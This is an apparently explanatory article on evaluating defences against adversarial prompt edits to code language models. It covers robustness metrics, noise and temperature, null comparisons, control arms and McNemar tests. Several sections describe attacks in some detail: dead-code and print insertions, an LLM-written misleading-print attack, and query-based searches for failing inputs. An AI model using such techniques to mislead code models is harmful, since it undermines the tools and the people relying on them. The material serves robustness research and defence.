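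Testers can also reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. Wang and colleagues used this setting for their main results. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, tested it by generating three programs from each original prompt. The test results differed among the three in only 2 of 324 cases, which they attribute to rounding differences on the graphics processors. When they edited a prompt, they could therefore attribute almost any change in outcome to the edit. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in a docstring made a 33-billion-parameter model leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder.

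*A Multi-Language Perspective* calls its approach greedy, which usually means temperature 0, but reports a temperature of 0.2. Some of its edits, such as adding a blank line after the docstring, give the same text every time, so their five "altered versions" are five attempts at one prompt. A Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters solved 63% of the C++ completion problems from the original prompts and 52% in all five attempts with the extra blank line. The study ran no null comparison, so the blank line and the repeated sampling could each account for any part of the difference.

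Noise can also distort a defence's apparent benefit. If fine-tuning makes a model's output less varied, its robust pass rate may rise even though prompt edits affect it as much as before. Choosing test prompts by their results can also produce a false gain. *CREME* (2025), which presents a method for editing a model's weights to make it more robust, warns that small changes in pass rate may reflect random generation, and keeps only the test prompts on which prompt edits cause a real deviation. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 problems, with or without prompt edits. If the tester runs each version once, about 25 problems will pass on the original prompt and fail on the edited one. If the tester keeps those 25 and runs the same model on the edited prompts again, about half will pass, so the score appears to rise from 0% to about 50% without any defence. After filtering,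 the tester should therefore run the undefended model again and use the new result as the "before" score.

For each prompt, *Code Roulette* (2025) runs the model several times on the unaltered text to produce reference programs. It then measures how much the generated code differs from these as it alters more of the prompt. A correct program written in a new style therefore still counts as a change.

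### ReCode's results

Wang and colleagues tested nine models from three families (CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J) with between 1 and 16 billion parameters. The averages over all nine were:

| Part of the prompt edited | Robust pass, HumanEval | Robust drop, HumanEval | Robust pass, MBPP | Robust drop, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 7.8% | 61% | 7.1% | 75% |
| Function name | 11.3% | 42% | 14.2% | 47% |
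| Code syntax | 10.0% | 73% | 2.5% | 93% |
| Code format | 21.1% | 43% | 20.6% | 46% |

They concluded that code models were most sensitive to changes in syntax, such as renamed variables and dead code, and that MBPP was the harder test of robustness. These figures are based on a much stricter test than worst-of-five. A model got credit for a problem under "docstring" only if it passed all five versions of all ten kinds of docstring edit, up to 50 prompts in all. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives results for single kinds of edit on MBPP. For the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen model trained mainly on Python, the robust drop was 5% when the docstring was translated into another language and back, 31% with typing errors, and 60% for all ten kinds together. Categories with more kinds of edit tend to show larger drops simply because the model has to pass more prompts, but this doesn't explain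 the result for syntax, which has fewer kinds than docstrings.

In one case from the same breakdown, robust drop reflects almost none of the change. When a 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model received the back-translated docstrings, its score rose from 22.1% to 22.2%, a robust drop of −0.47%. But robust relative was 6%, so about one problem in 16 had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

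Larger models had higher robust pass rates. The average rose from 17.4% for the 2-billion-parameter version of the Python CodeGen model to 21.7% for the 16-billion version. Robust relative also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%, and Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be overfitting. The rise may simply be because a model that solves more problems has more correct answers that the edits can break. On HumanEval with docstring edits, the larger model solved 50 of the 164 problems without edits and 21 under all the edits, while the smaller one solved 38 and 20. The smaller model therefore has the better robust drop, 47% against 58%, even though it solved fewer problems in both conditions. GPT-J had the lowest robust relative in that comparison, but it solved only 12% of the problems without edits.

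All of these models are small and weak by the standards of late 2026, so the sizes of their drops are mainly of historical interest. Later studies still use the same measures. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), for example, applies robust pass@k to the translation of C programs into Rust.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*A Multi-Language Perspective* extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript and tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. It also replaced HumanEval's roughly seven tests per problem with more than 700. The stricter tests exposed more wrong programs with and without edits, but the robust drop stayed about the same. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

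The study scored each model twice, once requiring a pass on all five altered prompts and once on at least three of the five. For the Qwen model on Java docstrings, the robust drop was 52% under the strict rule and 14% under the lenient one. When the format of Java code was changed, the drop under the lenient rule was −6%, which would suggest that the edits helped, but robust relative was 17%. The strict rule suits claims about attackers, because an attacker who can retry needs the model to fail only once. The lenient rule is closer to what an ordinary user would experience.

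The category averages in this study also depend heavily on one kind of edit. Magicoder solved 86% of the Java completion problems from the original prompts. It still solved 64% to 70% in all five attempts under five of the six kinds of syntax edit, but only 4% under dead-code insertion. Either dead code is extraordinarily damaging or many of those prompts are broken, and a reader who saw only the 57% average for syntax edits would have no reason to suspect either.

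Liu and colleagues applied similar measures to newer models, including Llama 3 and CodeLlama, and grouped the edits by size. Changes to single words did more damage than changes to whole sentences, and the general-purpose Llama 3 was sometimes more robust than CodeLlama, which Meta trained specifically for code.

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, made a before-and-after comparison of another sort. They tested 12 models before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. They point out that relative drop ignores differences in the models' clean scores and gives no single figure for the comparison, and they propose a ratio instead:

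relative robustness score = (clean − attacked, original model) / (clean − attacked, quantized model)

A ratio above 1 favours the quantized model. Fang and colleagues say that the ratio accounts for different clean scores, but it uses only the size of each model's drop. In the earlier example, where one model drops from 80% to 60% and the other from 50% to 45%, the ratio is 20/5, or 4, which favours the second model even though it scores lower in both conditions.

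The ratio is also unstable when the falls are small. One of its highest values in the study, 5.999, comes from a version of HumanEval with 164 problems, where one model may have lost six problems and the other lost one. If one model improves under attack while the other gets worse, the ratio is negative and has no clear meaning, so the results table shows only an arrow in such cases.

The quantized models did better in 51.59% of comparisons (65) and the originals in 42.86% (54), with 7 ties. Fang and colleagues conclude that quantized models are often more robust. But if the two types were equally robust and the comparisons were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time. The comparisons are also not independent, because each benchmark appears twice with different sets of tests.

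Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models with 1.3 to 235 billion parameters all lost accuracy on HumanEval under most kinds of noise in the prompt. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes to single words made HumanEval scores collapse almost completely because models copied the altered words into their code, which then failed to run. A defence that only stopped this copying would raise scores enormously without improving the model's reasoning, so it helps to read some of the failed programs before interpreting the scores.

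Leading models with similar scores on a standard test can differ greatly when the inputs change. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the output of short programs, then changed the programs' inputs, which also changed the correct answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the original questions. On the altered inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about a fifth, and it got every input right for only 56% of the programs, while Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy hardly changed. But when the new inputs made a program stop with an error, Gemini 3 Pro predicted the right error only 49% of the time.

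Other studies have moved away from counting failures on a fixed set of prompts. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025) weights each program's test result by the probability the model gave that program, then averages the change in score between the original prompt and its variants. This method can reveal a decline in reliability before it causes failures, but the full version needs access to the model's probabilities.

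Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure the smallest change in wording that causes a failure. They replace words in a task description with words of similar meaning, then submit the altered descriptions to the model, starting with those closest to the original, until it writes a program that behaves differently from the one it wrote for the original. Across 900 Java tasks and four older models, including Codex and Gemini Pro 1.0, this usually took two or three replaced words. Taking this measurement before and after adding a defence could show how much more of the wording an attacker has to change.

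The measure also needs a null comparison. The search took 14 to 15 queries per task on average, but a model that randomly wrote a different program one time in 15, regardless of wording, would also fail after about 15 queries. Submitting the original description repeatedly would show how often the program changes without any rewording. Because the measure compares the model with itself, it also counts a consistently wrong model as robust.

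### The smallest table worth printing

A report on a defence can give the essential results in two rows. The figures here are invented, for 100 problems with five altered prompts each:

| | Original prompt, one run | Original prompt, all five runs | Altered prompts, all five | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70 | 62 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Defended | 68 | 65 | 46 | 22 | 8 |

Robust drop falls from 43% to 32%, but the null comparison in the second column suggests a smaller improvement. The defended model solves six more problems under attack, but it also solves three more when the same prompt is repeated, so about half of the gain may come from steadier output. The gap between the second and third columns shrinks only from 22 problems to 19, which could be chance.

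The caption should state the number of problems, the kinds of edit, the number of altered prompts, the temperature and the attack budget. Counts are better than percentages because readers can use them to calculate robust pass, robust drop and robust relative. Readers also need the result for each problem to compare the models on the problems that both solve. These results fit in a small file published with the report.

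If the attack is a search, the third column becomes the number of problems for which the attack finds no successful input within its query budget. A search with hundreds of queries will eventually hit a random failure and record it as a success. The tester should rerun each successful adversarial input several times, run the original prompt the same number of times, and count the attack as successful only if the altered input fails clearly more often than the original.

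## A worked case: defensive prompts for code summarisation

The prompt that cut GPT-4's ASR from 21% to 4% comes from *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, which Zhang and colleagues released in November 2023. The paper gives enough figures for a reader to redo its comparison. In 2024, the same group tried the prompts against a second attack. The models tested are much weaker than those in use in late 2026, so the study is now more useful for learning to read such results than as a guide to current systems.

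### The task and the attack

Each model had to pick the name of a Python function from a list, given the function's body. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) had designed the attack in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* for a small network that predicts such names. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a network of this kind with 48 million parameters, using the network's weights to find damaging edits. They randomly sampled 1,000 functions that the network named correctly before the attack. The network correctly names only about 25% of the functions in the full dataset, so the sample probably leans towards easy ones.

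The attack could edit up to five places in a function by renaming local variables, parameters or object fields, replacing `True` or `False` with an equivalent expression, or inserting print statements or dead code. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a constructor for a class that sends notifications, all five edits were insertions: `print(pspace)` and four branches such as `if false: traverse = 1`.

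The code in this example has no indentation, because the small network takes a function as input in one run of words. This makes the attacked version slightly unfair, because a reader can't be sure where a false branch ends and might think the live line after it belongs to the branch. Some of the attack's effect on larger models may come from this ambiguity.

The full list of about 14,000 names was too long for GPT-3.5's prompt, so each model chose from the correct name and 499 random ones. The temperature was 0. GPT-4 named 670 of the 1,000 clean functions correctly and got 141 of those wrong after the attack, an ASR of 21.04%. (The counts here and below are calculated from the published percentages.) GPT-3.5 named 607 correctly and got 179 of those wrong after the attack, an ASR of 29.49%. The ASR was 22.99% for Claude 2 and 25.11% for the smaller Claude Instant. The 7-billion-parameter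 version of CodeLlama named only 90 clean functions correctly, largely because it wrote explanations when the task called for one word. Its ASR of 53.33% therefore means little, as the paper warns.

### Four defensive prompts

The prompts already included a few clean functions with their names as examples of the task. The few-shot defence added some attacked functions with their correct names. A handwritten defence was an instruction to remove "the if false statement and the print statement" before choosing a name.

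GPT-4 wrote the other two prompts. For the example-based prompt, it received pairs of original and attacked functions and had to write an instruction to reverse the changes. The resulting prompt asks the model to remove "extraneous and unnecessary lines or elements". For the edit-listing prompt, GPT-4 also received information about the kinds of edit. This prompt tells the model to remove added print statements and dead code, correct replaced literals, and restore renamed variables, parameters and fields, which covers every kind of edit the attack could make.

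The table gives wrong answers as a share of the functions each model named correctly without a defence. The clean columns are 100% minus the paper's accuracy figures.

| Prompt | GPT-4, clean | GPT-4, attacked | GPT-3.5, clean | GPT-3.5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 21.04% | 0% | 29.49% |
| Few-shot | 8.06% | 14.63% | 6.43% | 30.15% |
| Handwritten | 8.21% | 16.57% | 7.41% | 24.71% |
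| Example-based | 4.60% | 4.30% | 10.29% | 10.48% |
| Edit-listing | 5.04% | 3.86% | 5.70% | 6.07% |

The attacked columns show the published ASRs. The few-shot prompt helped GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5, which got 183 attacked functions wrong with the prompt and 179 without it. The prompt worked best on the Claude models, cutting the ASR to 9.70% for Claude Instant and 10.91% for Claude 2. Zhang and colleagues did not test the two generated prompts on Claude.

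### Reading the clean and attacked columns together

The study scores every prompt on the functions that the undefended model got right. This avoids the mistake of scoring each model on its own correct answers. As a side effect, if a prompt makes GPT-4 misname the clean form of a function and GPT-4 also misnames the attacked form, the ASR counts the attack as successful.

With the edit-listing prompt, GPT-4 got 5.04% of the clean functions wrong and 3.86% of the attacked ones, a difference of eight functions that may well be chance. So the attack no longer did any net harm, and the remaining errors on attacked code may have nothing to do with the edits. With the few-shot prompt, the attack still did net harm, raising the error rate from 8.06% on clean code to 14.63% on attacked code.

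The totals don't show which functions the model got wrong. GPT-4's 26 errors on attacked code could all be among its 34 errors on clean code, or they could all be on functions it got right before the attack. As a share of the 640 clean functions the defended model got right, the attack's success rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 4.1%. The paper does say that with the example-based prompt, every function the model named correctly in its clean form stayed correct after the attack. GPT-4's totals are consistent with this, with 31 errors on clean code and 29 on attacked code. GPT-3.5's are not, because it made 56 errors on clean code and 57 on attacked code, so at least one function must have gone from right to wrong.

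The published percentages for the two generated prompts also fit different totals from the undefended ASRs: 674 functions rather than 670 for GPT-4, and 544 rather than 607 for GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues probably ran the clean functions again and got a somewhat different set of correct answers. This hardly matters for GPT-4, but the GPT-3.5 set is about a tenth smaller, and the paper gives no undefended ASR for that smaller set. The fall from 29.49% to 6.07% therefore compares two different sets of functions.

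The errors on clean code probably make the prompts look worse than they are. The table includes only functions that the undefended model had named correctly, so a new prompt could lose correct answers but not gain any. Almost any change of wording would lose some. When GPT-4 had the option to answer "I don't know", it never did so on clean code, but its accuracy on all 1,000 functions still fell from 67% to 64.5%.

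A tester also needs a prompt's score on the other 330 or so functions to see whether the prompt lowers accuracy overall. That score could also point to a different explanation for the result. Perhaps the instruction to restore the code makes GPT-4 analyse the code more thoroughly, in which case it would also name more clean functions correctly. In the paper's demonstration, three of the four restored versions of the constructor included its missing name, `__init__`, which is the answer to the task. An improvement of this kind would be welcome, but it would not be specific to adversarial inputs.

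If the measured losses on clean code are accurate, whether a prompt is worth using depends on what share of inputs come from attackers. The edit-listing prompt gains 17.18 percentage points on attacked code and loses 5.04 on clean code, so it gives GPT-4 a net benefit only when more than about 23% of inputs are attacked. The break-even point is about 56% for the few-shot prompt and 65% for the handwritten one. For Claude 2, the handwritten prompt prevented only 12 errors on attacked code and caused 105 on clean code. Few real systems are attacked often enough to reach these break-even points, which is a good reason to measure the clean loss properly.

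### What happens when the model may abstain

With the option to answer "I don't know", GPT-3.5's ASR fell from 29.49% to 6.43%, almost as low as with the best prompt. But it abstained on 83.20% of the attacked functions. For the 607 functions it had named correctly in their clean form, the counts under attack were:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 428 | 179 | – |
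| May abstain | 63 | 39 | 505 |

Correct answers fell from 70.5% to 10.4%. Of the answers GPT-3.5 still gave, 38% were wrong, compared with 29% before. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left about 72 right and 30 wrong.

The option might still have some use as an alarm, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, because GPT-3.5 abstained much less often on clean code (27.8% of all 1,000 functions). But its accuracy on clean code fell from 60.7% to 40.6%, and someone would have to handle more than a quarter of ordinary inputs by hand.

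CodeLlama with the option to abstain had the lowest ASR in the study, 1.11%. It got one attacked function wrong and seven correct, and abstained on the other 82. With the few-shot prompt added, the ASR stayed at 1.11% and correct answers dropped to one. None of the five models gave more correct answers under attack when it could abstain. Any test that allows abstention should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, on both clean and attacked inputs.

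### How hard the attack tried

The attack fooled the small network it was built against only 44.76% of the time. Srikant and colleagues count wrong words in the predicted name, so this figure may not be quite comparable with the larger models' ASRs. They had reached 51.68% with five edits and about 60% with twenty, so a stronger version was available. Zhang and colleagues then tested the larger models on all the attacked functions, including the many "adversarial" inputs that had not fooled the small network.

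The search also ran without access to GPT-4 or the defensive prompts, while the defenders had examples of the attack and knew which kinds of edit to expect.

Zhang and colleagues defend both choices. They argue that a real attacker could use a transfer attack, because it needs few resources and no access to the large model's weights. They also say it is standard in research on defences to assume that the defender knows the attacker's kinds of edit and has some attacked samples. They regard their ASRs as lower bounds, because a list of 500 names is easier to defend against than one of 14,000.

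These are reasonable grounds for running the experiment, and the result supports the narrow claim that GPT-4 with the edit-listing prompt resists this set of attacked functions. But cost is a weak reason to stop there, because an attacker without the weights can still use the model's answers to guide a search, as MHM and ALERT do. The claim is also limited to the kinds of edit the defender is assumed to know. The lower-bound argument applies to both the undefended and defended scores, so the true ASR could well be above 3.86%.

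When Srikant and colleagues made the same kinds of edit at random, the small network's ASR was zero, so the search was responsible for all of the damage. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat this check on the large models, so it is unclear how much of the 21.04% is due to the search. GPT-4 might fail on a similar number of functions after five random insertions. In that case the prompt protects it from clutter, and the result would be weak evidence of protection against attackers. *Random Perturbation Attacks on LLMs for Code Generation* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with several of the same authors, reports that changes as simple as letter case and whitespace can severely affect GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on coding tasks.

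### The same prompts against a second attack

*Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, added an attack that uses a language model to write the misleading code. The attacker asks the model for the opposite of the function's correct name and puts that false name at the top of the function. The attacker then inserts a print statement with a blank, which the model fills with text that suits the false name, and finally deletes the false name. A function that starts a service might end up with a line that prints a message about stopping it.

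GPT-4's ASRs under the two attacks were:

| Prompt | First attack | Second attack, one print | Second attack, five prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.04% | 18.66% | 21.94% |
| Few-shot | 14.63% | 14.93% | 8.81% |
| Handwritten | 16.57% | 11.79% | 12.69% |
| Example-based | 4.30% | 12.84% | 17.91% |
| Edit-listing | 3.86% | 12.99% | 22.24% |

Against five print statements, the edit-listing prompt went from best to worst and did no better than having no defence. Its 22.24% is far above the 5.04% it gets wrong on clean code, so the attack did considerable harm here. The prompt tells the model to remove added print statements, the only kind of edit that the second attack leaves in the code, so knowing the kind of edit was evidently not enough.

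The wording may be part of the reason. The edit-listing prompt asks GPT-4 to remove *added* print statements, so it has to identify which ones were added. That is easy with `print(pspace)` and harder with a message that seems to belong in the code. The handwritten prompt, which held up much better, just tells it to remove the print statement. This doesn't explain the GPT-3.5 results, though. With five prints, GPT-3.5's ASR was 50.91% undefended and between 38.88% and 43.33% across the four prompts, and the handwritten prompt was not the best of them.

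The few-shot prompt's 8.81% is the best result in that column, but the paper doesn't specify which attack supplied the prompt's examples. If they came from the second attack, the prompt had an advantage over the others. The second attack is partly held out, but it was not designed to beat any of these prompts, and an attacker who had read the edit-listing prompt might do better.

Tests of similar prompts on other tasks have also had mixed results. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (2024) told code-writing models to ignore misleading snippets in the task. With this warning, GPT-4o recovered 54.5% of the performance it had lost to the attack on MBPP problems, while two CodeLlama models did slightly worse than without it. Phind 34B scored 73.7% on attacked HumanEval problems with the warning and 73.4% on clean ones without it. This suggests the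 warning might also raise clean scores, but the comparison doesn't include clean problems with the warning. In *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025) hid small bugs in familiar algorithms and found that a detailed warning left average accuracy on the attacked code unchanged at 16.7%. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues added a one-sentence security reminder to the prompts of coding agents that were working with misleading variable names. The average ASR fell from 22.3% to 19.2%, but it rose in 15 of the 30 combinations of agent and model.

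### Runs that would settle the question

A few thousand short queries would answer most of the open questions about the 2023 result. A tester would run all 1,000 functions, clean and attacked, with and without the edit-listing prompt, and publish the answer for each function. This would show how many correct answers the prompt loses on clean code, how many it gains, and which errors the attack causes. Running the clean functions a second time without the defence would show how many answers change between identical runs. Testing the functions with five random edits would show whether the attack's search for edits made any difference to GPT-4.

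To test the prompt against a determined attacker, the tester would also need to try edits that the prompt doesn't mention, and then run a search that queries GPT-4 with the prompt in place and keeps the edits that make it fail. If the ASR stayed near 4% after several hundred queries per function, that would be strong evidence that the prompt makes GPT-4 more robust. This seems unlikely, because the second attack reached 22% without a search.

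## Ruling out other causes: control arms and chance

Comparing a defended model with the original measures the effect of everything that changed between them. During adversarial fine-tuning, the model reads thousands more programs, gets used to a particular prompt format and may learn when to stop writing. Any of these changes could improve its results on altered prompts, and ordinary training data can produce all of them. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) described this as a common fault in machine-learning research, with papers proposing many changes at once and readers unable to tell which of them produced the gain.

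The remedy is a control arm, a version of the model that gets everything the defended version gets except the defence's active ingredient. For adversarial fine-tuning, a tester needs three arms:

- the original model, with no further training
- a control, which is the same model fine-tuned on ordinary examples
- the defended model, fine-tuned on altered versions of those examples

The gap between the original model and the control is the effect of further training, and the gap between the control and the defended model is the effect of the altered data. A claim about the defence should rest only on the second gap. Both fine-tuned arms need the same number of examples and training steps, and the tester should put equal effort into choosing settings for each.

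Defensive prompts need a control too. For the prompt that listed the kinds of edit GPT-4 should undo, a suitable control would be a prompt of similar length that tells the model to study the code carefully but doesn't mention edits. If the control cut the attack success rate nearly as much, the list of edits would account for little of the reduction.

### Six models fine-tuned on ordinary and altered data

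Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, ran all three arms. They used six base models: CodeGen 2B, StarCoder 1B and 3B, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, and CodeLlama 7B, which counts twice because they loaded it at two levels of numerical precision. All are small by late-2026 standards. They fine-tuned each model once on 30,087 programming instructions with answers and once on each of 32 altered versions of that data, producing 198 fine-tuned models. The alterations changed only the wording of the task descriptions, through typing errors, changes of letter case, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into another language and back.

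They tested on 161 HumanEval problems and 427 MBPP problems, but the result tables cover only HumanEval. The table below gives pass@1 when the altered training data and the altered test prompts both mix all the kinds of edit.

| Base model | Altered prompts: original | Altered prompts: ordinary data | Altered prompts: altered data | Unaltered prompts: ordinary data | Unaltered prompts: altered data |
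|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 3.0% | 17.9% | 17.7% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| StarCoder 3B | 3.1% | 23.6% | 23.8% | 25.3% | 24.3% |
| CodeGen 2B | 4.7% | 14.3% | 14.7% | 13.8% | 14.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 29.3% | 35.4% | 33.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B, half precision | 3.1% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.2% | 45.2% | 42.4% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Average | 6.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% | 30.9% | 29.9% |

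Of the 20.6-point rise from the original model (6.2%) to the defended model (26.8%), 20.1 points also appear with ordinary data. The remaining half point is less than one problem out of 161. Someone who compared only the original and defended models would credit the altered data with the whole rise.

The direction of the effect also varies between models. CodeLlama did 3.9 points better with altered data than with ordinary data at full precision, and 1.7 points better at half precision. The difference was 0.4 points or less for CodeGen and the two StarCoder models. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model of the six, did 2.8 points worse with altered data. If CodeLlama's two rows are averaged and counted as one model, the mean advantage of altered data shrinks to 0.1 points.

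It's unclear why ordinary examples help so much. The original StarCoder and CodeLlama models solve between 15% and 29% of the unaltered problems, but all of them solve about 3% of the altered ones. Because models of such different ability do equally badly on the altered problems, they probably share some shallow fault. For example, a model trained only to continue text may continue a garbled prompt in the same garbled style, and training it to follow instructions may fix that. Reading a few dozen of the failed programs would test this explanation.

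Training on altered data looks better when measured by relative drop, which averaged 78.2% for the original models, 12.8% for the control and 8.2% for the models trained on altered data. However, about half of the improvement over the control comes from lower scores on unaltered prompts. For StarCoder 3B, relative drop fell from 6.7% to 2.1%, but the share of altered problems it solved rose by only 0.2 points.

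Another version of StarCoder 1B, trained on word-level edits alone, is a more extreme case. It solved 16.5% of the problems containing such edits, while the control solved 18.4%. Its relative drop was still smaller (3.5% versus 13.6%) because its clean score was lower (17.1% versus 21.3%).

Liu and colleagues interpret their results more favourably, calling training on altered data "a more effective strategy for robustness than fine-tuning on clean data" that slightly reduces clean performance. They report that the relative drop is usually 4% to 6% lower. The average relative drop supports their interpretation, but the number of problems solved under attack hardly does. When they scored the style of the generated code, they concluded that fine-tuning itself was the main cause of the improvement, whatever the data. The same conclusion fits most of their results on altered prompts.

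One of their experiments lacks a control. They varied the amount of training data, with 60% of it altered, and found that doubling the amount reduced relative drop by 25% to 35% on average for four of the six models. But they didn't test twice as much unaltered data, which might have had the same effect. Only one of their 33 training sets was unaltered, and it was the original size.

### CodeFort's gain over its control

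A control arm can also strengthen the case for a defence. In *CodeFort*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen models of three sizes on the Stack, a large collection of real programs that the models had not seen. The control models were fine-tuned on the same data without edits. The scores below are robust pass rates for the model with 6 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP combined, with ten altered versions per kind of edit.

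| Training | Docstring | Function name | Code syntax | Code format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 12.83% | 14.36% | 2.20% | 25.47% | 13.71% |
| Ordinary data | 20.21% | 22.18% | 2.58% | 35.80% | 20.19% |
| Simple augmentation | 20.51% | 21.88% | 27.66% | 42.18% | 28.06% |
| Full method | 23.13% | 22.53% | 27.70% | 44.87% | 29.56% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 6.5 of the 15.9 points between the original model and the full method. The other 9.4 points are the gain over the control, and simple augmentation achieves 7.9 of them. The paper's headline figures also use the control as the baseline, with the robust pass rate rising from 14.79% to 21.74% on average across the three model sizes. The improvement would have looked 70% larger if the baseline had been the original models, at about 9.9%.

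Compared with the control, the full method also loses some clean performance, with an average clean score of 45.5% against 47.3%. The original model's average is 44.3%, so comparing the full method with the original model alone would have shown a small gain.

Simple augmentation replaces about a quarter of the training examples with altered copies, each with up to two kinds of edit. The drawback is that a model trained to predict every token also learns to write typing errors and dead code. The full method therefore masks such tokens, so the model reads them but training doesn't reward it for producing them. It also adds the altered copies alongside the originals instead of replacing them, and penalises the model when an edit changes its predictions:

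penalty = sum over unedited tokens of KL( p(next token | altered code so far) ‖ p(next token | original code so far) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. A similar penalty, applied after hiding a tenth of the variable and function names, makes the model depend less on any particular name.

Zhang and colleagues tested these parts separately on their smallest model, which has 350 million parameters. One comparison shows how closely a control may need to be matched. Adding altered copies at a rate of 25% makes only 20% of the training mix altered, because the originals stay in. They therefore retrained the version that replaces originals, with altered examples making up 20% of its mix, before comparing the two. Adding copies gave a robust pass rate of 11.0% and replacing originals gave 10.5%, a difference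 small enough to be due to chance. They also tried contrastive learning on whole programs, which earlier studies had used to make other kinds of code model more robust. It reached 7.8%, hardly better than the control's 7.5%.

For the 6-billion-parameter model, two-thirds of the full method's gain over the control comes from the syntax column, where the score rises from 2.58% to 27.70%. Function-name edits contribute almost nothing. A breakdown by kind of edit narrows the source further:

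| Syntax edit | Ordinary data | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 3.32% | 41.16% |
| Dead code, second variant | 14.39% | 55.15% |
| `for` loop changed to `while` | 50.35% | 50.81% |
| Operands swapped | 51.53% | 51.60% |
| Variables renamed, three variants | 37.07% to 49.28% | 36.03% to 49.35% |

Only resistance to dead code improved. The syntax score counts a problem only if it survives every kind of edit in the column, so the control's syntax score could not exceed its 3.32% on dead code, however well it handled renamed variables.

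In one of the paper's examples, a function must return `True` if all the numbers in a list are different. The prompt ends inside the branch for that case, just after a dead block, `if False: return True`. The control continues with `return False`, which gives the wrong answer. The full method's model writes `return True` in the branch and `return False` after it.

The training and test edits both came from ReCode. The control rules out extra training as the cause of the gain, so the model learned to ignore the kind of dead code ReCode produces. Held-out attacks are needed to test how it handles dead code from other sources.

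### Problems newly solved and newly lost

Even with a good control, the remaining gap may be due to chance. Suppose a control and a defended model each attempt 164 problems once under attack. The defended model solves 22 problems that the control fails and fails 10 that the control solves, for a net gain of 12 problems, or 7.3 percentage points. Both models get the same result on the other 132 problems, so those problems give no evidence about which model is better.

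If the defence made no difference, each of the 32 changed problems would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 32 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 10:

p = 2 × [ C(32, 0) + C(32, 1) + … + C(32, 10) ] / 2^32 ≈ 0.050

So a useless defence would produce a split this uneven about one time in 20. An approximate 95% interval for the gain is:

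(22 − 10)/164 ± 1.96 × √( 22 + 10 − (22 − 10)²/164 ) / 164

This gives 7.3 ± 6.7 points, or roughly 0.6 to 14, so the defence's true effect might be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice what the test measured.

The p-value depends on how many problems the defended model gained and lost, not only on the net gain. If it had gained 12 problems and lost none, p would be 0.0005. If it had gained 52 and lost 40, p would be about 0.25. Both are a net gain of 12 problems, or 7.3 points, so a report has to give the problems gained and lost separately. A net gain on a very small benchmark can also look more impressive than it is. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the significance test with 20 problems, of which one method fixes 8 and breaks 1. The net gain is 35 points, but p is still about 0.04.

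The interval above relies on an approximation that works best with large samples. For the same 32 problems, the simplest approximate version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.034, which looks more convincing than the exact 0.050. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar disagreement when comparing two models on a benchmark with 10,042 questions, where the approximate p was 0.049 and the exact p was 0.054. The evidence for a defence is nearly the same at those two values, so it makes little sense to treat 0.05 as a sharp cutoff.

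In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated a single model's accuracy on 100 questions and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They advise against using these intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the example with 164 problems, an interval based on the exact test runs from about 0 to 13 points.

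Matching the models' results problem by problem can detect smaller differences than comparing only their totals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how large a difference must be for p to fall below 0.05 when typical models solve about half of HumanEval. Without matching, the difference must be about 11 points. Matching lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

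A tester can also estimate in advance how many problems a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, Kotawala gives a standard formula that comes to:

number of problems ≈ 7.85 × (share of problems that change − gain²) / gain²

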